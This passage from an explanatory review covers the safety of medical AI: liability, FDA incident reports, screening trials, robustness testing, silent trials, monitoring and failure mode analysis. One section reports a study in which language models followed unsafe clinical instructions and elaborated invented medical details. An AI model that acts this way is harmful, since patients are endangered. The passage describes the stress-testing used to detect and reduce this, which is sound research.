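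A radiologist who dismisses an AI's alarm and turns out to be wrong looks worse legally than one who had no AI, but one who misses a bleed that the AI also missed looks no worse, and perhaps slightly better. The safest course for the radiologist is therefore to follow up every alarm, including the many false ones, but there is no added legal reason to search harder when the AI reports nothing. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests.

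Having radiologists read a scan before they see the AI's result may reduce this pressure. In a second experiment by the same group, published in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who disagreed with an AI that had correctly flagged a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, already knowing the AI's result, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Reading first without the AI also lets the radiologist form an independent opinion, which should help limit automation bias. But reading twice takes more time, and saving time is a common reason for buying the tool.

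These experiments measured the opinions of people who read a short description, not the verdicts of juries that had heard evidence and argued about it. They also did not test whether fear of a lawsuit changes what doctors do. That fear has some basis. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that health care providers remain liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. The American Medical Association is lobbying to change this. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the association called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended, and for hospitals, insurers and vendors to bear responsibility when they require staff to use a product that causes harm.

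### What the incident records contain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of malfunctions and injuries involving medical devices. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reported safety events involving devices that use machine learning. Most events (93%) were problems with the device, but the 7% that were problems with how people used it were about four times as likely to involve harm to a patient.

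It is often unclear from FDA medical device reports whether AI contributed to an event. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%), but could not tell for another 148 (35%) because the reports lacked enough information.

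Recalls are easier to count. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, or about 6%. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. But a device can stay in use during a recall while its software is corrected, and a company may issue a recall before anyone is hurt.

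Brittleness is especially hard to identify from these records. To test for it, an investigator would need the original input and the same version of the model, but an incident report usually describes what happened to one patient. If a scanner update caused a model to miss a tumour, the report might mention only a late diagnosis. Often there is no report, because nobody connects a cancer found a year later with a scan that the software rated as normal. People who follow a chatbot's advice at home are even less likely to appear in these records, since developers generally do not market general-purpose chatbots as medical devices.

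The reports also cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because the FDA's database does not record how often anyone uses a device. Ten injuries would be far more alarming in 1,000 uses than in ten million. Companies and hospitals also differ in how much they report, so a device with many reports may simply have a more careful manufacturer, and a small number of reports is not evidence of safety. The reports are good evidence that AI-enabled devices fail and that some failures involve harm to patients, but they cannot show how many patients brittle models have harmed.

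### Trials in which AI support held up

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems because they count the patients in both groups and compare the results with ordinary care. The largest success so far is in breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or screening supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). Two radiologists read every mammogram in the ordinary group. In the other group, according to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

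The main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear, and so are a good test of missed disease. HealthDay (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which works out to roughly 82 women compared with 93. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary screening, but the difference is too small to prove that AI reduced interval cancers. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

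The trial's design partly avoids the dilemma that Habli and colleagues describe. The AI saved time by selecting which mammograms needed a second reader, while a radiologist still looked at every one. But the trial tested one product in one country's screening programme, and it does not show, for example, what would happen after a change of mammography machine.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain some of the improvement.

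A trial of a language model in Kenya had a more modest result. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers have three years of training and provide much of the country's primary care. The officers in the trial treated more than 9,000 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Officers with AI kept better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

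Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to the AI. Even if they were right every time, finding no serious injuries caused by the AI among the 4,693 patients in the AI group would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about six per 10,000 patients (3 ÷ 4,693). A health service treating millions of people would need to know whether the rate was closer to six per 10,000 or to zero.

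The officers' most common mistake was to ignore good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert. The panel rated 918 of the tool's responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the panel considered their choice to follow it or not unjustified in 716, so at least 521 of those 716 choices involved rejecting some or all of the advice. The officers may sometimes have had good reasons they did not write down.

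A model's errors should be compared with those of ordinary care, which also fails many patients. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which used Danish mammograms from 2014 to 2018, the first radiologist to read each image caught 63.7% of the cancers that screening found or that appeared within two years. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible at the time.

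With a second radiologist and a procedure for settling disagreements, sensitivity rose to 73.9%. This still left 26% of cancers missed, compared with about 13% (0.363 × 0.363) if the two readers' misses had been independent and every suspicion from either had counted. The difference is partly because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. An AI reader can therefore help most by finding cancers that radiologists tend to miss. It helps much less if it misses the same cancers, or if radiologists defer to it and stop finding the ones it misses.

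## How can brittleness be measured and limited before a model is used?

Clinicians catch only some of a model's errors, so a hospital needs to find the model's weaknesses before anyone relies on it. Testers start with the model's intended use and list the changes in input that will occur there. They apply those changes at increasing strength and count how many correct answers become wrong, both overall and in the worst-affected group of patients. They then run the model on the hospital's own records, and finally on live cases with its output hidden from staff.

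Few developers report tests this thorough. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 such models and found no robustness test for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets. This is weak evidence because it is usually unclear how the datasets are related, and two of them might contain images from the same make of scanner. Developers had tested only 9.8% of the models on data from outside sites and 5.9% on shifted data. The survey was part of a short commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* and may have missed tests that developers did not publish.

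### From intended use to a list of changes

"Detects melanoma" is too vague a description of a model to test. If the description is "helps nurses in rural clinics decide which moles, photographed by phone, need a dermatologist", testers know to expect glare, blur, compressed files and off-centre moles.

Xian and colleagues call the resulting list a robustness specification and give two examples. A pharmacy chatbot should handle conversations of up to 12 turns, spelling mistakes, missing patient details and nonexistent drug names, and it should refuse requests for prescription drugs. A tool that drafts MRI reports should handle scanners from the four largest manufacturers and common image faults, and it may refuse an image that does not look like human anatomy.

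Many robustness tests limit the mathematical size of a change to the input, as adversarial attacks do. For text, the limit might be the number of letters a tester may alter. But "hypertension" and "hypotension" are only two edits apart and mean opposite things, so a model should respond differently to them. Testing with realistic changes drawn from the model's intended use avoids some of these mistakes, but a clinician still has to decide which changes should alter the answer.

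### Graded changes and the flip rate

A single severe test shows that a model can fail, but not how much the input must change before it does. To find out, testers might darken a photograph by 15% and then by 30%. They might also ask clinicians to read some of the altered images, because an error that clinicians make too is not evidence of brittleness.

Suppose a model classifies 200 photographs before and after a tester darkens them.

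| | Correct after darkening | Wrong after darkening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Wrong before | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Accuracy falls only from 80% to 75%, because 14 lucky corrections hide some of the new errors. The flip rate leaves those corrections out:

flip rate = 24 / 160 = 15%

Now suppose that 130 of the 160 photographs came from clinic cameras and 30 from phones. If 14 of the camera images (11%) and 10 of the phone images (33%) flipped, the worst subgroup result is 33%. A rural clinic that uses only phones should rely on that figure, not the average.

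With a language model, testers should also repeat the unchanged question, since some answers change by chance. The flip rate measures only over-sensitivity. To find under-sensitivity, testers also need to make changes that should alter the answer, such as doubling the body weight in a dosing question, and count how often the model repeats its old answer.

### How many cases are enough?

A model that passes every test case can still fail on others. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

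| Cases tested without a failure | True failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that passes all 300 cases could still fail one patient in 100. If only 30 of the 300 came from one subgroup, the model could fail one in ten patients in that subgroup.

Only patients who have a disease count in a test of how often a model misses it, so if 2% of patients have the disease, a hospital must collect about 15,000 records to get 300 relevant cases. The cases must also be independent. Ten altered versions of each of 30 mole photographs give 300 results, but evidence about only 30 moles.

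Small subgroups can also look worse than they are. In the example above, ten flips in 30 phone images are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 51%. Suppose a hospital checks 20 subgroups of 30 patients each, and the true failure rate is 10% in all of them. There is still about a 78% chance that at least one subgroup will show a failure rate of 20% or more. Testers should check the worst subgroup again on new cases before concluding that the model performs worse on it.

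Researchers often ignore this uncertainty when they publish results. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) complain in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that researchers report accuracy to two or three decimal places without a confidence interval, then rank models by differences that their test sets are too small to establish.

### An agent that plans the tests

Choosing and simulating realistic changes takes expertise that many hospitals lack. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, a program that uses a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to plan tests for an image classifier. The user first answers questions about the clinical task, the equipment and the patients. Two instances of the language model then debate which measures to use and which of 22 kinds of simulated change to apply.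 The software runs the tests on a sample of the images, and the language model writes a report with advice on retraining. An audit takes less than ten minutes on a laptop and costs under $0.50.

Kuhn and Buettner applied it to a prize-winning melanoma classifier from 2020, which they said rural clinics would use with phone cameras. Modest changes in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. It also did worse when the mole was small in the frame, and it was overconfident. Its AUROC fell by more than 15% on a separate collection of less carefully framed photographs. That drop supports the general warning, but the photographs differed in many ways at once, so it does not show how much the lighting mattered.

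A person should still check the agent's conclusions. In its plain-language summary, the agent warned that the classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting. But at a sensitivity of 0.47 the classifier would miss more than half, and it missed 41% even before the lighting change. The choice of tests also depends on what the user says. In one debate, the agents dropped strong image compression from the plan because the user had said the images were of roughly the same quality.

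### Local data and the silent trial

A hospital can next test the model on its own past records, but these may differ from live data. Staff may since have filled in missing values or stored the images in another format. A silent trial tests the model on live data without putting patients at risk.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The team had built a neural network to predict from ultrasound images which babies' swollen kidneys would need surgery. These kidneys swell because urine does not drain properly. The swelling often goes away by itself, but some babies need surgery to remove a blockage. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may order invasive tests that involve radiation.

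From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. The team later compared the predictions with the decisions to operate. The table shows what happened at each stage.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent dataset | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
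| Same dataset, with age and side of the body added to the model | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same dataset, original model, after correcting the image files | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent dataset, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent dataset, the model flagged all 523 kidney scans, although only 136 showed a kidney that needed surgery. The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61) and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, but giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped.

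The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84. A doctor would hardly notice the difference between the two formats, so this is a clear case of brittleness. The model had predicted that every baby needed surgery, but the doctors did not see its predictions.

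Correcting the files restored the model's ability to rank patients but did not fix its threshold, so it still flagged about three-quarters of the kidneys that did not need surgery. Even in the second silent dataset, with 711 scans, only about one flag in five would have been correct.

Kwong and colleagues also reported a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup they could measure, which they took as support for the model's safety, but some subgroups were too small to support that conclusion. The second dataset contained only six scans of girls whose kidneys needed surgery. The model flagged all six, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%. The dataset had only one such scan among patients with swelling on both sides. The paper gives the confidence interval for both groups as 1.00 to 1.00, which wrongly suggests certainty. Many scans also came from the same children,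 so even the overall figures are based on fewer independent cases than the number of scans suggests.

A silent trial cannot show whether staff would follow bad advice or ignore good advice, because they never see the predictions. It also has to wait for outcomes. *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests measuring something that happens sooner and tracks the outcome. The Toronto trial used the decision to operate as its outcome, but that decision depends on the surgeon and the family as well as the kidney.

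Hospitals have no agreed way to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found wide variation in how the trials are run and how success is measured. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) recommends adding stress tests at this stage, for example on images with severe metal artefacts or anatomy unlike the training data. These tests are useful because a few months of ordinary patients may include none of the rare cases in which a model is most likely to fail.

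### More varied training data

When testing exposes a weakness, developers can add training images with the change that caused the errors. They can collect these images from more hospitals and machines or make them by altering existing ones, a method called augmentation. Adversarial training, described earlier, is a type of augmentation that uses changes calculated to fool the model.

Kuhn and Buettner compared AutoAugment, a standard set of alterations, with alterations that ModelAuditor recommended. They trained four networks to find cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, then measured the networks' balanced accuracy on slides from a hospital not included in the training data.

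| Network | Familiar data | New hospital, no augmentation | New hospital, AutoAugment | New hospital, agent's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.0% | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG-19 | 98.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Vision transformer | 98.3% | 73.8% | 86.4% | 88.4% |

The vision transformer lost 24.5 percentage points at the new hospital, and retraining it as the agent advised recovered 14.7 of them, or 60%. The other networks recovered between 29% and 70% of their losses. But the paper's abstract reports a recovery of 15–25%, which may refer to percentage points or to other measures.

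AutoAugment alone recovered about half of the transformer's loss. Most of the benefit for that network therefore came from some variety in the training images, and the agent's extra two points were within the uncertainty of the results. The agent's advice made more difference for skin images. When the team trained networks on images from Vienna and tested them on images from an Australian clinic, AutoAugment lowered the AUROC of three of the four networks, while the agent's choices raised all four, by 0.002 to 0.049. More variety is not always better, because some alterations can destroy useful evidence, such as the colour of a mole.

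A new audit concluded that the retrained transformer could now "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". But its accuracy was almost ten points lower at the new hospital than on familiar data. The audit tested only simulated changes, which evidently did not cover every difference at that hospital. Developers who train and test a model on the same changes may get a reassuring result for the same reason.

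### Why a model can be confident when it should refuse

No training set covers every case, so a system also needs a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The model's own confidence is a poor guide because a standard classifier has to divide all its probability among the categories it was built with, even when an input fits none of them.

Suppose a chest X-ray model has two categories, pneumonia and normal, and gives each a score. It calculates the probability of pneumonia as

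*P*(pneumonia) = e^(*s*₁) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂))

where *s*₁ is the score for pneumonia and *s*₂ the score for normal. A typical case of pneumonia might score 5 and 2, which gives a probability of 95%. If someone uploads a knee X-ray by mistake, the scores might be −6 and −9. Neither category fits, but the probability is again 95% because only the difference between the scores matters. Training did not correct this behaviour because it included no knees.

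Extreme values can also produce false confidence. Suppose a risk model calculates the score 0.05 × (heart rate − 120) and uses the logistic function to convert it into a probability. A heart rate of 80 gives a score of −2 and a risk of about 12%. If a nurse types 800 by mistake, which is an impossible heart rate, the score is 34 and the predicted risk is almost exactly 100%.

Simple software rules can stop some of these errors by rejecting impossible measurements, images of the wrong body part, or data from patients outside the intended age range. In Toronto, a check that each image had the same file format as the training data would have caught the fault on the first day.

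A more general method compares the model's internal features for a new case with those of its training cases:

*d*² = Σ [(*zᵢ* − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*]²

Here *zᵢ* is the new case's value for feature *i*, *μᵢ* is the average in the training data, and *σᵢ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature usually varies. A large *d* means the case is unusual. If developers set the limit so that 99% of familiar cases pass, the method will needlessly refer about ten of every 1,000 ordinary patients. It can also miss a new disease if the network gives it the same feature values as a familiar one. Comparing the answers of several separately trained copies of the network, as the Moorfields team did with its eye scans, provides another warning.

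Language models need a similar test. Xian and colleagues suggest showing a model a chest X-ray and asking it to diagnose a knee injury, to see whether it points out that the relevant image is missing. They note that robustness tests do not yet include the kinds of uncertainty that doctors often face.

### How many cases to refer to a person

Letting a model abstain when it is unsure reduces its errors but gives clinicians more work. Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the hospital refers the cases where the model is least confident to clinicians, who get 10% of those cases wrong.

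| Cases referred | Model's errors on the rest | Error rate on the rest | Clinicians' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 of 1,000 | 8.0% | 0 | 80 |
| 100 (10%) | 40 of 900 | 4.4% | 10 | 50 |
| 200 (20%) | 20 of 800 | 2.5% | 20 | 40 |
| 400 (40%) | 6 of 600 | 1.0% | 40 | 46 |

Referring 400 cases gives the model its best error rate but does not give patients the best result. The model would have made 14 errors on the second 200 cases, whereas the clinicians make 20. At five minutes a case, reading them would also take about 17 extra hours. A hospital should refer a case only when a person is likely to do better, or when the possible harm justifies a second opinion. (The table counts all errors equally, so a real decision would also weigh missed disease against false alarms.)

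The calculation assumes that errors occur mostly among the low-confidence answers. Suppose a new scanner produces 50 images that the model classifies with high confidence, and it gets half of them wrong. If the hospital still refers the 400 least confident cases, the error rate among the remaining 600 rises from 1% to about 5%. A system that abstains based on confidence therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. Testers should also measure how often the system abstains in each subgroup, because a tool that abstains on most photographs of dark skin offers those patients little benefit, even if its other answers are accurate.

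### Safety reminders for language models

Language models also make errors by following unsafe instructions, and an easy way to reduce these errors is to add a short safety reminder to the prompt. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study led by Mount Sinai in New York that tested this with 20 open-weight models. The models received clinical cases with instructions that could conflict with the patient's safety, and chose from harmful and safe actions. The reminders encouraged them to verify such instructions or refer the decision to someone else.

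Across all tests, the reminders cut the share of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, a relative reduction of about 39%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

The study produced more than ten million answers from only 601 cases, of which 501 were artificial variants of 50 templates and 100 came from a database of hospital records. The large number of answers makes the average for these cases precise but does not show how the models would handle other kinds of case. The study used prepared multiple-choice questions and did not estimate risk in real hospitals. A hospital that adopts a reminder should also test it with safe instructions, because a model that questions every order would delay care.

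The researchers repeated each test ten times, and in 80.4% of these groups of ten, the model's answers all fell into the same category. In some of the other groups, the answers switched between safe and harmful. If a model chooses a harmful action in 10% of runs, a tester who asks once has a 10% chance of seeing it, and asking ten times raises that chance to about 65%.

Medical Economics (2025) reported that in an earlier Mount Sinai study, six language models without safeguards repeated or elaborated on invented medical details in up to 83% of simulated cases. Cautionary prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

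### Monitoring after release

Scanners, patients and software keep changing, so a hospital has to keep testing a model after adopting it. Few researchers have studied how to do this. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 studies of what happens to clinical AI after development, and not all of those covered tools in live use. Most of the 18 came from wealthy countries, with an emphasis on radiology.

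Software can give the fastest warnings by tracking signals that do not depend on patients' outcomes, such as the share of patients the model flags, the share of missing measurements, the types of file it receives and how often it abstains. A sudden rise in the flag rate to 100%, as in Toronto, would be obvious within a day. El Arab and colleagues describe radiology services that recorded false positives by scanner manufacturer and looked for images that had failed to reach the model. These signals show that something has changed but not whether patients are worse off.

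Outcomes are more informative but often arrive late. If a hospital screens 500 people a week and a missed cancer typically takes a year to cause symptoms, it will have screened about 26,000 more people before the first errors become visible. Fosset and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on outcomes such as deaths and length of stay. The hospital also has no comparison group of similar patients treated without the model, so a change in outcomes may have another cause.

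Successful treatment also distorts the outcomes, as described earlier. El Arab and colleagues cite research showing that monitoring methods that account for this distortion can keep a hospital from retraining a good model on misleading data.

Doctors usually investigate only the patients a model flags, so some outcomes are never recorded. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and tests confirm the disease in 400 of those flagged. The positive predictive value is 40%, but the sensitivity is unknown because nobody tested the other 9,000. If 500 of those have the disease, the model found only 400 of 900 cases, a sensitivity of 44%.

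The hospital can get a better estimate of the model's sensitivity by testing a random sample of the unflagged patients. If it tests 300 and finds no disease, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for the disease rate among unflagged patients, or 90 people. The sensitivity is then probably at least 400 out of 490, or 82%. This requires 300 extra tests, which may be acceptable if the test is a second look at an X-ray but not if it is a biopsy.

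## How are clinicians and patients meant to catch risks early?

Many failures of medical AI depend on facts about care that are missing from the data. An X-ray file does not record that doctors had already treated the patient, and a clinic's records do not list the people who gave up trying to send a photograph. Clinicians and patients often know these facts. Early engagement means involving them in choosing, designing and testing a tool before it enters routine care.

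The main reason to ask them early is to avoid rework. If a clinician points out a faulty definition before training, the developer can rewrite it, but if the fault emerges later, the developer may have to relabel the cases, retrain the model and repeat the tests. Regulators may also have to reconsider a product after a substantial change, as Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) note in *The medical algorithmic audit*.

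In *AI in Medicine Is Overhyped*, an October 2022 opinion article in *Scientific American*, Visar Berisha and Julie Liss of Arizona State University call for involving clinicians and patients "early in the design process" to make the training data more representative, the measures of success more relevant and the model's advice more appropriate. The article is mainly about inflated accuracy. Published models built on small data sets tend to report higher accuracy than those built on large ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Berisha and Liss blame researchers who adjust a model until it does well on the held-out cases, and the tendency of weaker models to go unpublished.

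### Choosing the problem

In the earlier example of a phone-based mole tool for nurses in rural clinics, a clinician can say what would happen after the tool gives a result. If the nearest dermatologist has a six-month waiting list, quicker detection may only lengthen the list. A patient might say that the real difficulty is getting a first appointment with the nurse. Either comment could lead the team to change the project or drop it.

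Liu and colleagues recommend writing down both the intended use and the intended impact. For a hip-fracture detector, the intended use was to find breaks near the top of the thigh bone so that staff could admit the patient to an orthopaedic team. The intended impacts included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. A detector that found every fracture but did not shorten the wait for surgery would fulfil its intended use without having all of its intended impact. The team should also list any outcomes so serious that they must never happen.

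### Defining labels and selecting data

A clinician can often tell what a label is based on. Doctors rarely remove a mole that looks harmless, so "benign" may mean that a laboratory examined the tissue or only that a doctor was not worried. The team can then decide which cases need stronger evidence, such as a later check that the mole has not changed.

Clinicians also know when information enters the record. Hospital coders usually add diagnosis codes for billing after a patient has gone home, without recording when the diagnosis was made, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*. Yet Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, found that 40.2% of published models that predict events during a hospital stay used these codes as inputs. In their own study of 180,640 patients,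 models trained on the codes predicted deaths in hospital very accurately, but the most important codes included those for brain death and palliative care, which come too late for a useful warning.

This fault is called leakage, because information about the outcome has leaked into the inputs. As with a shortcut, testing on held-out records does not expose it. A doctor or nurse who reads the list of inputs and asks when each one becomes available could find it in an afternoon. The developer should then remove every input that staff would not have when the model makes its prediction.

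Patients can spot a different problem with the record, a mismatch between its terms and the way people describe symptoms. Someone might tell a nurse that a mole "catches on my shirt" and never call it raised or growing. If the form offers only medical terms, the nurse may tick "no change". The team could add everyday phrases to the form, or ask patients to try it before using it to collect data.

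When the team selects images, a clinician may notice signs of treatment, such as the chest drains and ink marks described earlier. The team can fix this by checking when staff took each image and including enough from before treatment. A patient may notice that some people are missing, such as those with old phones, poor eyesight or nobody to photograph a mole on their back.

Some finished products still cannot assess every patient. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* describes the use of DERM, a commercial skin cancer tool, in north-west England. DERM cannot assess patients under 18, people with four or more lesions, or lesions that are ulcerated, larger than 2.3 cm or obscured by hair, tattoos or scars. Excluding these cases is safer than using the tool on them, but the clinic then needs another route to a dermatologist that is as quick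 as the main one. Liu and colleagues warn that such exclusions can otherwise create a two-tier service.

### Setting the threshold and designing the display

Clinicians and patients should help decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Patients may disagree about which error is worse. A person who has had melanoma might accept many needless biopsies, while someone with a mole on their face might worry more about scars.

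Patients may also notice burdens that the usual measures hide. Suppose the mole tool has a specificity of 90%, so it wrongly flags one harmless mole in ten. For someone with 20 harmless moles, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

if the errors are independent. A developer who counts moles would report a false alarm rate of 10%, but this person would almost certainly receive a warning. The team could report false alarms per person as well as per mole, and arrange a second check before anyone with many moles has a biopsy.

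Clinicians, patients and developers can also agree in advance on what Liu and colleagues call a hard stop, a minimum level of performance below which the hospital immediately withdraws the tool.

How software displays a result affects what people do with it. A nurse who sees "risk 0.23" may not know whether to refer the patient, and a result that appears after the patient has left is of little use. A patient who reads "low risk" may take it to mean "not cancer" and ignore a mole that later changes. The display should state the next step and which changes would need a new check. If the software rejects a photograph, it should offer an appointment instead of just asking for another picture.

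### Ranking the risks

A team may identify dozens of possible failures in these discussions and needs a way to decide which to tackle first. *Failure mode and effects analysis* is a method from the aerospace and car industries that hospitals have used since the early 1990s. People who know different parts of a process work together to map each step and list what could go wrong, why, and what would follow.

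Liu and colleagues made this method part of their five-stage medical algorithmic audit. Auditors define the tool's purpose, map the tool and the care around it, collect documents and data, test the tool, and decide what to change. The failure analysis begins during the mapping and guides the tests. A "failure mode" is a tendency to go wrong under particular conditions, so a single unexplained error does not count as one.

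The group scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to get a *risk priority number*. Here are two illustrative examples for the mole tool, scored from 1 to 10.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model mistakes ink marks for signs of cancer | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 |
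| The software rejects a blurred photograph | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 |

The ink failure gets a high severity score because a model that relies on ink may also miss melanomas nobody has marked. The failure is uncommon but hard to detect, because the wrong answer looks like any other answer. Blurred photographs are common, but they cause only a short delay and the nurse sees the rejection at once. The ink problem therefore takes priority. If the clinic told staff to photograph every mole before marking it, the frequency score might drop to 1 and the overall risk score to 72.

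A patient could change this ranking. If people send in their own photographs, a patient might point out that someone with an old phone may give up after the third rejection. The clinic would not know that this person still needed help, so the difficulty of detection might rise from 2 to 8. The new number would be 4 × 7 × 8 = 224, slightly above the ink failure's. If giving up delayed a melanoma diagnosis, the severity score should rise too.

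The hip-fracture audit used simpler scales, from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant the failure could cause injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant it could happen several times a day. The auditor did not score detection because most failures would have been hard to notice in the existing workflow and so would have received nearly the same score.

The auditor read through the hip-fracture model's errors and found that many involved abnormal bones or joints. The auditor then labelled all such hips in the data and found that the model's error rate on them was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. After a finding like this, a developer can retrain the model. A hospital usually cannot alter the model, but it can require a person to check these patients' scans, stop using the model for these patients, or stop using it altogether. In this case, the auditor recommended further monitoring, and excluding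 patients with deformed thigh bones if the failure was confirmed.

### The objection to multiplying ranks

The scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, call the multiplication "mathematically flawed". In one of their examples, failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both come to 192. Raising the severity, the first number, by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

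The same problem affects the mole tool. A nuisance that happens almost daily and is hard to spot could score 3 × 9 × 8 = 216, the same as the ink failure. Hospitals also disagree about what counts as a high number. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of children's hospital care, includes one study with a cut-off of 65 and another with 212.5, though they may have used different scales. Liu and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that the number is "not a measure of safety" and advise against using a cut-off to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

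A more serious problem is that a group can't score a failure that nobody thinks of. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. The comparison was small, and staff do not report every incident. The teams consisted of health professionals, and a patient who had waited for a late dose might have mentioned the risk.

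The teams' mapping was more reliable than their scoring. A researcher who watched staff at work found the same main steps that the teams had described. The method therefore seems most useful for organising a discussion between people who see different parts of care. A team can still use the scores to rank failures, but it should separately review every failure that could kill someone, whatever its score.

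It is also unclear who should do this work. Liu and colleagues point out that an audit requires clinical and computing skills, and few clinicians are trained in both. In a 2022 protocol, Kale, Liu and Denniston planned to try the audit on DERM in Birmingham and interview the people involved about whether it helped them find and report safety problems.

### First supervised use

A silent trial cannot show how people respond to a model's advice, so the next step is to let a few clinicians see the output while others supervise. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) list what researchers should report about such studies in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, known as DECIDE-AI. They compare these studies to the early phases of drug testing, which check safety in small groups before large trials measure the benefit.

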